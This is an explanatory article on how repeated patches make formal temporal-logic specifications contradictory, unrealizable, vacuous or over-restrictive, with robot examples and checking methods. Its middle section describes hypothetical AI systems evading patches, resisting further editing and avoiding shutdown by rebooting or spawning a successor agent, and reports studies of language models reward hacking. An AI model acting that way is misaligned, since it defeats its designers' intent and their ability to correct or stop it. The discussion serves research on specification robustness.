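# How Repeated Patching Makes Specifications Vacuous, Contradictory or Unrealizable, and How to Check for It

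## Specifications, patches and the four ways a patched specification fails

A formal specification states what a system must and must not do, in a logic whose formulas have exact meanings. It consists of clauses, and a system complies only if it satisfies every clause. Engineers can build the system themselves and check it against the specification, or give the specification to a synthesizer, a program that constructs a compliant controller or reports that none exists. Researchers have used synthesis for robots, device drivers and hardware bus protocols.

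A specification captures only part of what its writers intended, so a system can satisfy it and still defeat its purpose. The usual repair is a patch, an edit that rules out the behaviour somebody has just seen, most often by adding a clause. Patches accumulate, and each new clause must be compatible with all the older ones. After enough edits, the specification may require something impossible, require almost nothing, or exclude the work its writers wanted done.

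### A delivery robot in an aisle

Take a delivery robot that shares an aisle with people. At every step it reads two inputs, r (somebody requests a delivery) and h (a person is in the aisle), and then sets two outputs, m (the robot is moving) and d (it is delivering). It sees the current inputs before it chooses its outputs. Its designers begin with two clauses:

- G(r → F d): a delivery eventually follows every request.
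- G(d → m): delivering requires moving.

The notation is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying computer programs. An LTL formula is true or false of a trace, which is an infinite, step-by-step record of one complete run of the system and its environment. G means "always", F means "eventually", and X means "at the next step". The formula "a W b" means that a holds until b does, or forever if b never does. *Spectra* (Maoz and Ringert, 2019), which describes a specification language for synthesis, defines F and G using a single "until" operator, with F a short for "true until a" and G a short for "not eventually not a".

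A formula's exact meaning often permits more behavior than the English sentence beside it. F includes the present step, so a robot that delivers at the moment of the request complies. A robot that delivers a million steps later complies too, because the first clause sets no deadline. A single delivery can also satisfy five requests.

Both clauses are guarantees, that is, clauses about what the system must do. An assumption is a clause about what the environment will do, on which the system may rely. The aisle robot has no assumptions yet. For a real example, Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, assumed that the forklift's station sensor keeps the same reading while the forklift stands still. (GR(1) is a fragment of LTL that admits only clauses about initial states, single steps and recurring events, and in return allows fast synthesis.)

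A specification is satisfiable if at least one trace meets all its clauses. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) defines a stronger property, realizability, which requires a strategy that meets the guarantees against every environment behaviour that keeps the assumptions. Many traces satisfy the clause G(d ↔ X r), "deliver exactly when a request will arrive at the next step", but it is unrealizable because the robot must choose d before the environment chooses the next r, and the environment can always choose the opposite value.

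The aisle robot's two guarantees are realizable, because a robot that moves and delivers at every step satisfies both for all inputs. But nobody would want a robot that delivers even when nothing has been requested. Conner and colleagues point out that, for their own robot supervisors, a realizable specification can yield a controller that cycles forever through states from which it cannot reach its configured goal.

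### The patching loop

Suppose the designers build a more sensible controller, run it, and record this trace (1 for true, 0 for false):

| Step | r (request) | h (person) | m (moving) | d (delivering) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 onwards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A person steps into the aisle at step 1 and the robot drives at them. The trace nevertheless meets both guarantees, since neither of them mentions h. The designers therefore add a third:

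- G(h → ¬m): the robot does not move while a person is in the aisle.

The recorded trace now violates the specification at step 1. If the robot stands still at that step instead, the trace satisfies all three clauses. The designers run the robot again and watch for more unexpected behavior.

People who train agents by reinforcement learning follow the same loop, with a numerical reward in place of the clauses. They call behaviour that earns the reward in an unintended way *reward hacking* or *specification gaming*. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two repairs: revising what the agent earns reward for, and changing the environment to enforce constraints that the designers had left implicit. The aisle patch is closer to the second, since everyone had assumed that the robot would not hit people. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty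 and Brunskill (2025) describe the routine as specifying a reward, training an agent, watching it and editing the reward by hand. They conjecture that this process can eventually produce usable rewards but is slow, ad hoc and dependent on expertise that many domain experts lack.

The forklift went through the loop on real hardware. One synthesized controller made the forklift lift cargo when it had already lifted cargo, which destroyed the lifting mechanism. Maoz and Ringert then added a guarantee that the forklift never lifts while loaded and never drops while empty. The patch needed a new variable to track whether the forklift was loaded, so the specification grew by more than one line.

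Another repair to the forklift specification took several attempts. Maoz and Ringert had assumed that after the robot turns, its distance sensor reads clear at the next step. They inspected the resulting controller and found nothing wrong, but when the physical forklift ran, it turned in a corner, faced the other wall and stopped. Weakening the assumption to "turning eventually leads to a clear reading" would have handled the corner, but it let the blocked forklift turn once and then wait for the obstacle to go away. The corrected version assumed a clear reading only if the robot keeps turning or backing and does not choose to stop or drive forward. The synthesizer produced a controller that satisfied the specification as written, and the first two versions both allowed one that stopped in front of an obstacle and stayed there.

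### Why one patch leads to another

In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky predicts such sequences for any system that searches for the best option by some criterion. Suppose the criterion ranks option X highest, and the designers penalize a category that they believe covers everything objectionable about X. The features that put X at the top still count as much as before, so the next-best option is likely to be one much like X that falls just outside the penalized category.

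His example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. It behaves well until it becomes capable enough to consider giving people heroin. The programmers penalize heroin, so it plans to use cocaine. They penalize every prohibited drug, so it plans to invent a new one. When they forbid it to forcibly administer any psychoactive drug, it turns to using an external machine, then to paying humans to do it and to advertising the drug for voluntary use. After the last penalty, the AI goes back to harmless chores and all seems well. It then becomes capable enough to resist further editing, and finds that it can alter human brains to produce their own opiates.

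Each patch works on the options the system has when the programmers write it, but fails when the system gains new options. A period without failures after a patch is therefore weak evidence that the patch covers what the programmers meant.

Arbital lists three preconditions. The system must search in a way that lets a similar option meet the original criterion when one option is blocked. The domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the relevant neighbours of the blocked option. And the designers must lack an exact test for the outcomes they value. Noughts and crosses fails the richness condition, because one can check that no other square is a disguised equivalent of the centre. Chess is rich, but a program can identify a won game exactly, so nobody has to patch its definition of winning. The aisle robot falls between these cases. Its four signals allow only sixteen combinations at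 any step, and a computer can reason about all of them. But the aisle itself is as rich as any other place, and h is true only when the sensor reports a person.

A companion entry, *patch resistant*, describes difficulties that most simple fixes only move somewhere else, and traces them to two sources. The first is that some strategies, such as avoiding shutdown, serve almost any goal. If an AI is penalized for deleting its shutdown code, it may write a function that reboots it afterwards; if it is penalized for running after shutdown, it may build a second agent to carry on its work. The second is that what people value is too complex for a short description to capture, however often it is amended. The entry uses the label to caution against naive solutions and does not claim that such difficulties are unsolvable. Yudkowsky advises having an AI choose among strategies that people have actively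 approved, instead of among all conceivable strategies minus a list of bans.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that he broadly agreed but doubted anyone would build a system to maximize something "but rule out some bad solutions" with an ad hoc penalty, because such a design looks hopeless. He read the argument as a reason to avoid explicitly defined goals altogether. He may be right about very capable AI, but his reply is less reassuring about the specifications people write today, which are explicit by design and do get patched, as in the forklift example.

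Some experimental evidence comes from *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a language model in simulated systems of rules, many reconstructed from real regulations with the historical amendments removed. The model proposed plans and earned reward for their outcomes. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, a patch for that loophole was added to the rules in the next prompt, and any plan that violated a patch earned nothing. Five of the simulations were extended from 10 rounds to 100. The best scores mostly came early, but the model kept finding new loopholes to the end. In the simulations of pharmaceutical patents and credit cards, later plans kept the underlying exploit and adapted to the wording of the patches. The paper's explanation is that many patches addressed the visible form of an exploit but not its mechanism.

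Many of the late plans scored poorly, so the patches may well have made the exploits somewhat less rewarding. The simulator was also a language model, and Liu and colleagues offer the results as evidence for a mechanism and don't claim to have measured real-world damage. Still, the results roughly match the pattern Yudkowsky predicted.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a contrasting result. The experimenters took a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat on its training task and applied a flat penalty whenever they detected a hack. As they raised the penalty, cheating also fell on programming problems outside the training set, from 38% to 15% on one collection and from 14% to 3% on another. The two results are compatible because Liu and colleagues' patches each described one exploit in words, while the *Countdown-Code* penalty applied to hacking in general. The experimenters could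 recognize hacking because they had access to the true reward or a label for hacking. In Yudkowsky's terms, they had something close to an exact test, and his third precondition did not hold.

Most people who write specifications have no such test, only a handful of bad examples. Stuart Armstrong, who also works on AI alignment, proposed having the system generalize from those examples. He imagines a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and a red one, and the list of bans grows. Under Armstrong's proposal, the robot would treat the list as data and learn the general behaviour the patches are meant to exclude, which here is breaking any vase. He notes that even the first ban requires some generalization, since it has to cover white vases in every location and lighting. He left open whether enough examples would let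 a system infer very different restrictions, and whether it might instead learn to manipulate the people who write the patches.

A modern method by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues uses a similar idea. It keeps the human-written reward and adds a correction learned from judgements about which of two runs is better. Training discourages changes where the original reward already ranked a pair correctly, and favours lowering the reward of the worse run where it ranked a pair wrongly. On a suite of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method matched or beat the alternatives and needed substantially fewer judgements, although the judgements came from a formula rather than from people. The learned correction is a neural network, however, and not a new clause that people can read alongside the old ones, so anyone who needs an explicit text will still have to edit it.

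### Four ways to fail

A specification that has gone through many patches can fail in four ways.

- Contradiction: no trace meets all the clauses.
- Unrealizability: some traces meet all the clauses, but no system can keep its guarantees against every environment that keeps the assumptions.
- Vacuity: the system satisfies a clause although some part of that clause has no influence on the result.
- Over-restriction: the clauses exclude behaviour that the authors wanted to allow.

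A specification can fail in several of these ways at once. Over-restriction, unlike the other three, depends on what its designers wanted, which the clauses do not record. A specification can be unrealizable before anyone patches it. Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013) remark in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* that initial specifications are often unrealizable, frequently because their assumptions about the environment are inadequate. The aisle robot's specification, by contrast, became unrealizable when its designers added G(h → ¬m), because a person who never leaves the aisle can now hold up a requested delivery for ever.

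## Working out what an edit can break

The aisle robot's designers now have an unrealizable specification. So far they have responded to every problem by adding a guarantee, but that won't work here, because a robot that cannot meet three guarantees cannot meet those three and a fourth. Whether an edit narrows or widens what the system may do determines which faults the edit can cause, which it can fix, and which checks the designers need to repeat.

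### Adding a guarantee

This follows because any trace that meets both the old guarantees and the new one also meets the old ones. Likewise, any strategy that enforces all of them against every environment that satisfies the assumptions also enforces the old ones against those environments.

If no trace satisfies the old guarantees, none satisfies the longer list, and if no strategy can enforce the old guarantees, none can enforce the longer list. A trace that the designers wanted but an old guarantee forbids also stays forbidden. A new guarantee can therefore introduce contradiction, unrealizability or over-restriction, but it cannot remove any of them. Maoz and Shalom (2021), in *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications*, call a property monotonic if, whenever a set of clauses has it, every set containing those clauses has it too.

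Monotonicity also helps to locate a fault. A core is a set of clauses that has the fault but loses it if any one clause is removed. If the last version was realizable and the edit only added a guarantee, every core must contain the new guarantee, since a core without it would have made the last version unrealizable too. The aisle robot's specification has one core, which consists of all three guarantees. Without G(r → F d), the robot could stand still forever. Without G(d → m), it could deliver without moving, and without G(h → ¬m), it could move while h was true. Adding the newest clause introduced the fault, but the designers could repair it by changing any of the three.

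Larger specifications often have several cores. Maoz and Shalom use the example of a lift that serves three floors. It must start on the lowest floor, visit every floor infinitely often, and not move up when nobody has pressed a button. If nobody ever presses one, the lift never leaves the lowest floor. The specification has nine guarantees and six cores, and the guarantee about not moving up belongs to all six. It is the only one that an engineer could remove or weaken on its own to make the specification realizable.

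Seeing only one core can mislead an engineer. *Debugging Unrealizable Specifications with Model-Based Diagnosis* (Könighofer, Hofferek and Bloem, 2010) gives an example with three clauses. The first requires an output to be on whenever an input is off, the second requires the output to be off whenever the input is on, and the third requires the two to agree infinitely often. The environment can force a conflict with the third clause by holding the input off forever or by holding it on forever. An engineer who sees only the conflict for "off" may keep rewriting the first clause, but the conflict for "on" will remain.

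### Adding an assumption

An assumption restricts the environment instead of the system. A strategy that succeeds against every permitted environment also succeeds against any subset of them, so a new assumption cannot make a realizable specification unrealizable. But it can fix an unrealizable one. Suppose the aisle robot's designers assume GF ¬h, meaning that the aisle is clear infinitely often. A robot that moves and delivers exactly when the aisle is clear then meets all three guarantees. *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* defines a repair as a set of extra assumptions that make the specification realizable.

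That condition is very easy to meet. Könighofer and colleagues point out that replacing any assumption with "false" makes a specification realizable, because no environment can satisfy it and the system then has no obligations. They leave assumptions out of their search for faulty clauses because every assumption would be flagged as a possible fault. A less extreme assumption for the aisle, G ¬h ("nobody ever enters"), also restores realizability, but the clause about stopping for people would then never apply, and people do enter aisles. After adding an assumption, designers need to check that the task has not become trivial.

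Of the two aisle assumptions, GF ¬h is weaker, because G ¬h implies it. It is also safer to rely on, because it holds in more environments. Often neither of two candidate assumptions implies the other. For these cases, *A Weakness Measure for GR(1) Formulae* (2018) proposes a numerical measure based on the Hausdorff dimension (a notion of size from geometry) of the set of infinite traces that a formula allows. It also gives conditions under which the numbers agree with implication.

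For satisfiability, assumptions count like any other clause, so each one can only reduce the set of traces that satisfy the whole specification. An impossible assumption therefore makes a specification contradictory, even though the specification is still realizable. Designers who run only the realizability check will miss the contradiction.

Under ordinary implication from assumptions to guarantees, a system could break a guarantee first and then force the environment to break an assumption, which would excuse it. GR(1) synthesis uses a stricter reading, under which the system may break a step guarantee only after the environment has broken an assumption. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) suggests checking realizability under both readings. If the answers differ, the specification's writers should find out why. The paper adds that such differences are not uncommon,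 because engineers typically build specifications step by step and add assumptions as they need them.

### Clauses that the others already imply

Suppose the aisle specification also contains G(h → ¬d), "no deliveries while a person is in the aisle". This clause is redundant because delivering requires moving, and the robot does not move while a person is there. It will stay redundant however many guarantees the designers add, because if some clauses imply another, any larger set containing them implies it too.

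The redundant clause can take effect again when the designers delete another clause. Suppose they try to restore realizability by removing G(d → m). Without the redundant clause, the specification would become realizable, but the robot could satisfy it by standing still and setting d at every request. With the redundant clause, the specification stays unrealizable because that clause takes over the role of G(d → m), and a person who never leaves the aisle still blocks every delivery.

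### Exceptions, removals and the checks they need

Adding an exception to a guarantee weakens it. Suppose the designers change G(h → ¬m) to G((h ∧ ¬r) → ¬m), so that the robot stops for people unless a request arrives at that step. The specification becomes realizable, and a robot that moves and delivers exactly when it reads a request will satisfy it. But that robot also drives at anyone in the aisle when a request arrives, which is close to what the clause was meant to prevent. Weakening a guarantee cannot create a contradiction or make a specification unrealizable, but it can allow bad behaviour that the specification used to rule out. Designers should keep the traces that prompted earlier patches and test them again after such an edit.

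Some exceptions do more than weaken a guarantee. The exception "unless the robot is carrying medicine, in which case it must keep moving" weakens one guarantee and adds another. An exception to an assumption gives the environment more freedom, which can make the specification unrealizable.

| Edit | What it can break | Checks to run |
|---|---|---|
| Add a guarantee | It can cause contradiction, unrealizability or over-restriction, and can make older clauses redundant. | Check satisfiability and realizability. Check whether the other clauses now imply the new clause or an old one. Test examples of wanted behaviour. |
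| Add an assumption | It can make the task trivial, contradict other clauses, or be false of the real environment. | Check satisfiability. Check that the environment can keep its assumptions whatever the system does, and that the guarantees still have an effect. Compare the assumption with recorded runs. |
| Add an exception to a guarantee | It can readmit bad behaviour, empty the clause of effect, or make a redundant clause active. | Test the recorded bad traces again. Check that the clause still forbids something, and look for clauses that have become active. |
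| Remove a clause | Removing a guarantee can readmit bad behaviour or make a redundant clause active. Removing an assumption can cause unrealizability or over-restriction. | For a guarantee, test the recorded bad traces and look for newly active clauses. For an assumption, check realizability and test examples of wanted behaviour. |

Many real edits fall under more than one row. For example, a designer might add a guarantee, which makes the specification harder to realize, together with the assumption that makes the guarantee achievable, which makes it easier. The designer then can't infer from the old realizability result whether the new version is realizable, and needs the checks from both rows.

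### Comparing two versions automatically

People do not always know whether an edit strengthened or weakened a specification, especially after rewriting several clauses. Ma'ayan, Maoz and Ringert (2025), in *Evolution-Aware Heuristics for GR(1) Realizability Checking*, built a tool that determines this. They wanted to save time, because a realizability check can take minutes and specification writers run it often. The tool keeps the previous version and its result, compares that version with the new one, and derives the new result from the old one where it can.

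It compares assumptions with assumptions and guarantees with guarantees. Within each it treats three kinds of clause separately:

- Initial clauses. The tool joins all the old ones into one formula and all the new ones into another. If some state satisfies the old formula but not the new one, the edit strengthened the initial clauses. If some state satisfies the new formula but not the old one, it weakened them.
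- Step clauses. The test is the same, except that it looks at a state together with the next one.
- Recurrence clauses, which have the form GF p. The tool compares these one at a time. It reports a weakening if no single new clause implies some old one, and a strengthening if no single old clause implies some new one.

One edit can both strengthen and weaken a clause. If the designers replace "do not move while a person is in the aisle" with "do not move unless there is a request", the new version also forbids movement in an empty aisle when there is no request, but it allows movement while a person is in the aisle if there is one.

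Three rules then settle realizability without any further analysis of the system and its environment:

- If the comparison finds no change, the old result stands.
- If the old version was unrealizable and the edit only strengthened guarantees or weakened assumptions, the new version is unrealizable.
- If the old version was realizable and the edit only weakened guarantees or strengthened assumptions, the new version is realizable.

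These results apply the earlier monotonicity arguments to whole groups of clauses. Ma'ayan and colleagues prove them by tracing how each edit changes the set of states from which the system can win.

Comparing recurrence clauses one at a time is fast, but it misses implications that depend on several clauses together. Suppose a specification contains GF d, "the robot delivers infinitely often", and the step clause G(d → m). Somebody adds GF m, "the robot moves infinitely often". This changes nothing, because every delivery involves moving. But the tool compares GF m with GF d without using the step clause, so it reports a strengthening. Such errors can make the tool run an unnecessary check, but never make it skip a necessary one. According to Ma'ayan and colleagues, comparing the complete meaning of both versions would be at least as hard as checking realizability.

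Clauses such as G(r → F d) complicate the comparison further, because synthesizers translate them into GR(1) by adding hidden variables. For this clause, the added variable records whether a request is outstanding. Before comparing the two versions, the tool has to match their hidden variables. About 56% of the specifications in the study had such variables.

### Edits by eleven student teams

Ma'ayan and colleagues tested the tool on SPECVER25, a corpus of specifications from 11 teams of third-year computer science undergraduates. Each team worked on four tasks during a semester-long course, for a total of 44 projects. In one task, a robot patrols a grid whose targets are sometimes blocked. In a second, two robots share a lift to reach and turn off lights. The other two tasks involve escaping from a guard and trapping an intruder. The students' development software logged their use of the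 synthesizer. The researchers dropped identical files and paired consecutive versions, which gave 3,100 pairs. Of the recorded versions, 59.16% were realizable, 40% were unrealizable and 0.84% hit a ten-minute time limit.

The next table groups the pairs by what the comparison found. The last column shows the tool's running time as a fraction of the ordinary check's, using the geometric mean over pairs whose ordinary check took more than a minute.

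| Old version | Edit | Pairs | Share | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | No change in meaning | 444 | 14.3% | 0.03 |
| Unrealizable | Guarantees only stronger, assumptions only weaker | 95 | 3.1% | 0.02 |
| Realizable | Guarantees only weaker, assumptions only stronger | 214 | 6.9% | 0.04 |
| Realizable | Step and recurrence guarantees only stronger, assumptions only weaker | 740 | 23.9% | 0.89 |
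| Unrealizable | Step and recurrence guarantees only weaker, assumptions only stronger | 560 | 18.1% | 0.21 |
| Either | Only initial clauses changed, in a direction that could alter the result | 88 | 2.8% | 0.02 to 0.03 |
| Any | None of the above | 959 | 30.9% | Ordinary check |

The three rules settled about 24% of the pairs. For another 45%, the tool still had work to do but could start from the old result. On the slow pairs where either applied, it was about eight times faster than an ordinary check. The typical check sped up much less, with the median time falling from 4.03 seconds to 3.55 and the average from 34.6 to 23.4. Of 28 applicable checks that had timed out, 19 now finished, but two that used to finish timed out.

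Reusing the old result helped least in the largest group of pairs where it was of any use. In these 740 pairs, a student started from a realizable version and, apart from any changes to initial clauses, only tightened guarantees or loosened assumptions. Most ordinary patches are of this kind. The tool saved about 11% of the time on the slow pairs, and the saving was not statistically significant. Checking realizability after adding a guarantee to a working specification is therefore likely to take nearly as long as a full check.

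Students who had an unrealizable version mostly edited it in ways that could make it realizable. They loosened guarantees or tightened assumptions in about 600 pairs, including those where only initial clauses changed. In 95 pairs they tightened guarantees or loosened assumptions and then checked again, although by monotonicity the specification had to remain unrealizable. Some of them may have been building another part of the specification, but a tool that reported this immediately would have saved them the wait.

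Ma'ayan and colleagues do not report how often an edit made a realizable version unrealizable, but their published counts narrow it down. Any such edit must be among the 740, the 45 pairs in which a realizable version changed only in its initial clauses, or the 959 that fit no category, because the remaining pairs either are settled by the three rules or started from an unrealizable version. If about 59% of the old versions were realizable, as in the corpus overall, the 740 amount to roughly two in five edits to a realizable version, but it is unknown how many of them made the specification unrealizable. The number can't be inferred from the 40% of versions that were unrealizable, since those could come from many faults that were fixed quickly or from a few that took students a long time to fix.

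Related studies point to the same problem but do not give the rate. In *Using Reactive Synthesis*, Ma'ayan and Maoz (2023) followed an earlier class through more than 500 versions of more than 80 specifications and listed unrealizability among the obstacles to wider use of synthesis. In a study of development methods, Ma'ayan and the same two co-authors found fewer unrealizability issues when participants built specifications in modules.

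It is uncertain how far the percentages apply to other settings. The final specifications were modest, with a median of about 73 lines, 11 assumptions and 14 guarantees, and all four tasks concerned robots. Ma'ayan and colleagues argue that their rules depend more on the structure of an edit than on the skill of the person making it, and they found similar trends across the tasks, but they accept that industrial projects may differ. The data are also limited as evidence about patching because students were writing these specifications for the first time. The logs record what changed between versions but not why, so the counts mix repairs made after a bad run with features that a team was still adding.

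## Checking that the clauses do not contradict one another

The student teams kept testing realizability. Checking whether any trace meets every clause is simpler and comes first. If no trace does, the robot cannot comply even in a fully cooperative environment.

### How a satisfiability check works

The checking program, or solver, joins all the clauses, including the assumptions, into one formula. *Variable and clause elimination for LTL satisfiability checking* (2013) restates the known result that every LTL formula has a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy it. A Büchi automaton is a finite graph whose edges carry conditions on the signals and some of whose states are marked as accepting. It accepts an infinite trace if some path through the graph matches the trace and visits accepting states infinitely often. The formula is therefore satisfiable exactly when a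 path leads from the start to a cycle that contains an accepting state. If the solver finds such a path, it can print an example trace made of a lead-in followed by a loop that repeats forever.

The number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. According to *A traditional tree-style tableau for LTL* (2016), the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory and is at least as hard as every other problem that can be solved within that limit. All known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. *On complexity of propositional Linear-time Temporal Logic with finitely many variables* (2017) proves that the problem stays PSPACE-hard even with a single variable, so using few signals doesn't guarantee an easy check. Typical specifications are far from the worst case, though. *STLSat* (2026), which deals with signal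 temporal logic (a relative of LTL for real-valued signals), describes automated tools as deciding consistency in seconds.

The result of this check also depends on how the designers encode numbers. Suppose one clause requires the robot's speed to exceed 2 and another requires it to stay below 1. If a tool replaces each comparison with an independent true-or-false signal, it can set both to true and miss the contradiction. Heim and Dimitrova (2024) give a less obvious example in *Translation of Temporal Logic for Efficient Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis*. A variable x starts at zero, and each step adds either 1 or a fixed positive number y, yet the specification requires x to eventually fall to −10,000. Replacing the arithmetic with Boolean signals hides this contradiction. Their method recovers it by deriving that, from the second step onwards, x is always at least −9,999 and y at least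 1.

### A contradiction among three clauses

Suppose the aisle robot gains a self-test, with t true at the steps where it runs. A robot drives off with a faulty brake, so the designers forbid movement before a self-test. Then a self-test gives a false reading because the motors are cold, so they forbid a self-test before a movement. The next robot complies with both rules by standing still for ever, and they add a third patch:

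- ¬m W t: no movement before a self-test.
- ¬t W (m ∧ ¬t): no self-test before a movement.
- F m: the robot moves at least once.

The ¬t inside the brackets requires the movement to come strictly before the test. Without it, the robot could satisfy all three clauses by moving and testing in the same step.

Any two of the three clauses can be satisfied together. A robot that never moves and never tests meets the first and second. One that tests at step 0 and moves at step 1 meets the first and third, and one that moves at step 0 and never tests meets the second and third. A reviewer who compares each new clause with each old one will therefore approve all three.

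To see that the three together are contradictory, consider what the robot can do at step 0:

- If it only moves, it breaks the first clause.
- If it only tests, it breaks the second.
- If it does both, it also breaks the second, because no movement came before the test.
- If it does neither, it breaks nothing, but it faces the same three clauses again at the next step.

The automaton for these clauses therefore has one usable path, a loop on which the robot neither moves nor tests. The loop never satisfies F m, so it contains no accepting state.

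A specification with 20 clauses has 190 pairs of clauses, 1,140 triples, and more than a million subsets in all. Checking the full set is enough, because if it is satisfiable, so is every subset.

### Finding the clauses responsible

If the clauses are contradictory, designers need a core, which is a contradictory set that becomes consistent if any clause is removed. They can find one by removing each clause in turn and checking the rest. If the rest is still contradictory, the clause stays out; otherwise it goes back in. The remaining clauses form a core, because removing any one of them made a larger set consistent and so makes this smaller set consistent too. This takes n further checks for n clauses.

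When applied to the aisle robot's three original guarantees and the three self-test clauses, the procedure discards the original guarantees one by one and then has to keep all three self-test clauses.

The order in which clauses are removed can change which core the procedure finds. Suppose the specification also assumes GF r, meaning that requests keep arriving. Requests require deliveries, and deliveries require movement, so the robot has to move even without F m. If the procedure tries removing F m first, it discards that clause and ends with a core of five clauses: GF r, the two delivery clauses and the first two self-test clauses. Deleting F m would not resolve the contradiction. The first two self-test clauses belong to both cores, so weakening either of them enough would repair both.

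Even a small specification can have a huge number of cores. No core contains another, so by Sperner's theorem 20 clauses can have at most 184,756 cores, the number of ways to choose 10 clauses from 20. A specification can reach that limit if, for example, a robot visits one of 20 shelves at each step and each shelf has a clause requiring a visit during the first nine steps. Any nine of these clauses can be satisfied together but no ten can, so every set of ten is a core. Listing them all would be pointless, because they all arise from the robot having only nine steps for 20 visits.

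### How contradictions build up

Random 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science, gives a rough model of accumulating patches. There are n variables, each true or false, and m clauses. Each clause forbids one of the eight possible combinations of values for three randomly chosen variables. A given assignment satisfies a clause with probability 7/8, so the expected number of assignments that satisfy all the clauses is 2ⁿ(7/8)ᵐ.

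With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ possible assignments, and the expected number that satisfy every clause drops below one after about 519 clauses. Most instances become contradictory well before that. Experiments and calculations from statistical physics put the threshold near 4.27 clauses per variable, or 427 clauses here. The expected number of solutions at that point is still about 219,000, because a minority of instances have huge numbers of solutions while many have none. As the number of variables grows, the change becomes abrupt, so that almost every instance just below the threshold has a solution and almost none just above it does. In this model, a specification can remain satisfiable through hundreds of added clauses and then become contradictory within a few more, without any single clause being responsible.

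Real patches are not random, so they may conflict less or more often than the analogy suggests. Designers usually have some good run in mind when they write a patch. If they save one such run and check that it satisfies each new clause, the specification stays satisfiable however long it gets. Some patches, such as G(h → ¬d) in the aisle example, exclude no behavior that the other clauses allowed. But patches also tend to concentrate on a few signals, which makes conflicts more likely. The self-test example became contradictory with only three clauses, all about movement or testing.

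Contradictions in engineering specifications also tend to be more local than those in random instances. In a large random instance just above the threshold, even the smallest contradictory subset typically contains a sizeable fraction of the clauses. *Scalable Analysis of Real-Time Requirements* (Langenfeld, Dietsch and colleagues, 2019), a study of specifications at the car-parts maker Bosch, reports that timing conflicts seldom involve all the requirements. Many involve only two or three timed requirements, together with untimed ones that link their signals. A core is therefore likely to be short enough for a person to read.

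### Conflicts that appear only in some circumstances

The aisle robot's designers now connect it to the fire alarm, f, and add G(f → m) so that it clears the aisle during a fire. This clause conflicts with G(h → ¬m), "no movement while a person is in the aisle", whenever f and h are true together, because the robot must then both move and stand still. The solver will still return "satisfiable", perhaps with an example trace in which the alarm never sounds, since the clauses are compatible on every trace where f and h never coincide.

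Designers can expose the conflict by adding the scenario F(f ∧ h) as a temporary clause and checking again, though it is hard to think of the right scenario. *Extracting Unsatisfiable Cores for LTL via Temporal Resolution* (2012) recommends this kind of query and notes that an unsatisfiable core then shows which parts of the specification rule the scenario out.

Goal-conflict analysis, a method that Axel van Lamsweerde and colleagues developed for requirements engineering, treats such scenarios systematically. It separates the goals from domain properties, which are facts about the world in which the system operates. A boundary condition is a formula B that meets three requirements:

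- B, the domain properties and all the goals are contradictory together.
- If any one goal is left out, the rest are satisfiable together with B.
- B is not simply equivalent to "at least one goal fails".

F(f ∧ h) meets all three conditions for the fire and safety clauses. If the designers respond to the three-way contradiction in the self-test by deleting F m, and the specification doesn't assume that requests arrive, it becomes satisfiable again. But F r is then a boundary condition for the two remaining self-test clauses and the two delivery clauses, so the robot can satisfy all four only if nobody ever requests a delivery.

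Renzo Degiovanni and colleagues automated the search for boundary conditions, first by decomposing the formulas systematically and later with a genetic algorithm. A standard test case is a mine pump that, as *Structural Similarity of Boundary Conditions and an Efficient Local Search Algorithm* (2021) describes it, should turn on when the water is high and off when there is methane. The obvious boundary condition is high water and methane together.

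High water and methane occurring together is not the only boundary condition. *Identifying Boundary Conditions with the Syntax and Semantic Information of Goals* (2022) lists others, including this one: the water is high now and the pump is off at the next step, or at some time there is methane and the pump is on at the next step. This satisfies the definition, but it only describes a pump that breaks one goal or the other, not what forces it to. It is also the weaker condition, because if high water and methane occur together now, the pump will be either off or on at the next step, which makes one half of the description true. A search that favors general conditions will therefore discard the useful condition and keep this one.

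*How to Identify Boundary Conditions with Contrasty Metric?* (2021) places the search for boundary conditions in a cycle of identifying, assessing and controlling conflicts. Assessment matters because a boundary condition may be rare or harmless. In the aisle, a fire with a person in the way is rare, but a wrong choice then would do the most damage.

### Timing conflicts

Deadlines create conflicts that are harder to foresee, since the events that cause them may be seconds apart. In *rt-Inconsistency* (2011), Post, Hoenicke and Podelski studied these conflicts in requirements from Bosch. They call a set of requirements rt-inconsistent if some finite run has broken none of them so far, but every continuation of that run breaks at least one.

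In one example, two requirements govern a car's infrared lamps. After a diagnostic request, the lamps must not stay off for more than 10 seconds, but they must also stay off for 6 seconds after a request. If the request signal comes on at second 4 and stays on until second 10, the lamps must be on by second 14 under the first requirement and off until second 16 under the second. Both requirements can easily be met when the request is brief.

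Engineers can fix this by deleting or weakening a requirement, or by adding two more, that a request lasts at most 3 seconds and that at least 10 seconds pass before the next one. Adding clauses can remove an rt-inconsistency because the new clauses exclude the runs that lead into the dead end, but it can never remove an outright contradiction. Both additions constrain the incoming request, so they act as assumptions, and somebody has to confirm that the diagnostic equipment behaves that way.

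The definition catches conflicts between obligations that are already pending, but not the clash between the fire alarm and the person in the aisle. Those clauses act within a single step, so every compliant run has a compliant continuation in which f and h do not coincide. Designers need a scenario query, a boundary condition or a realizability check to find this clash.

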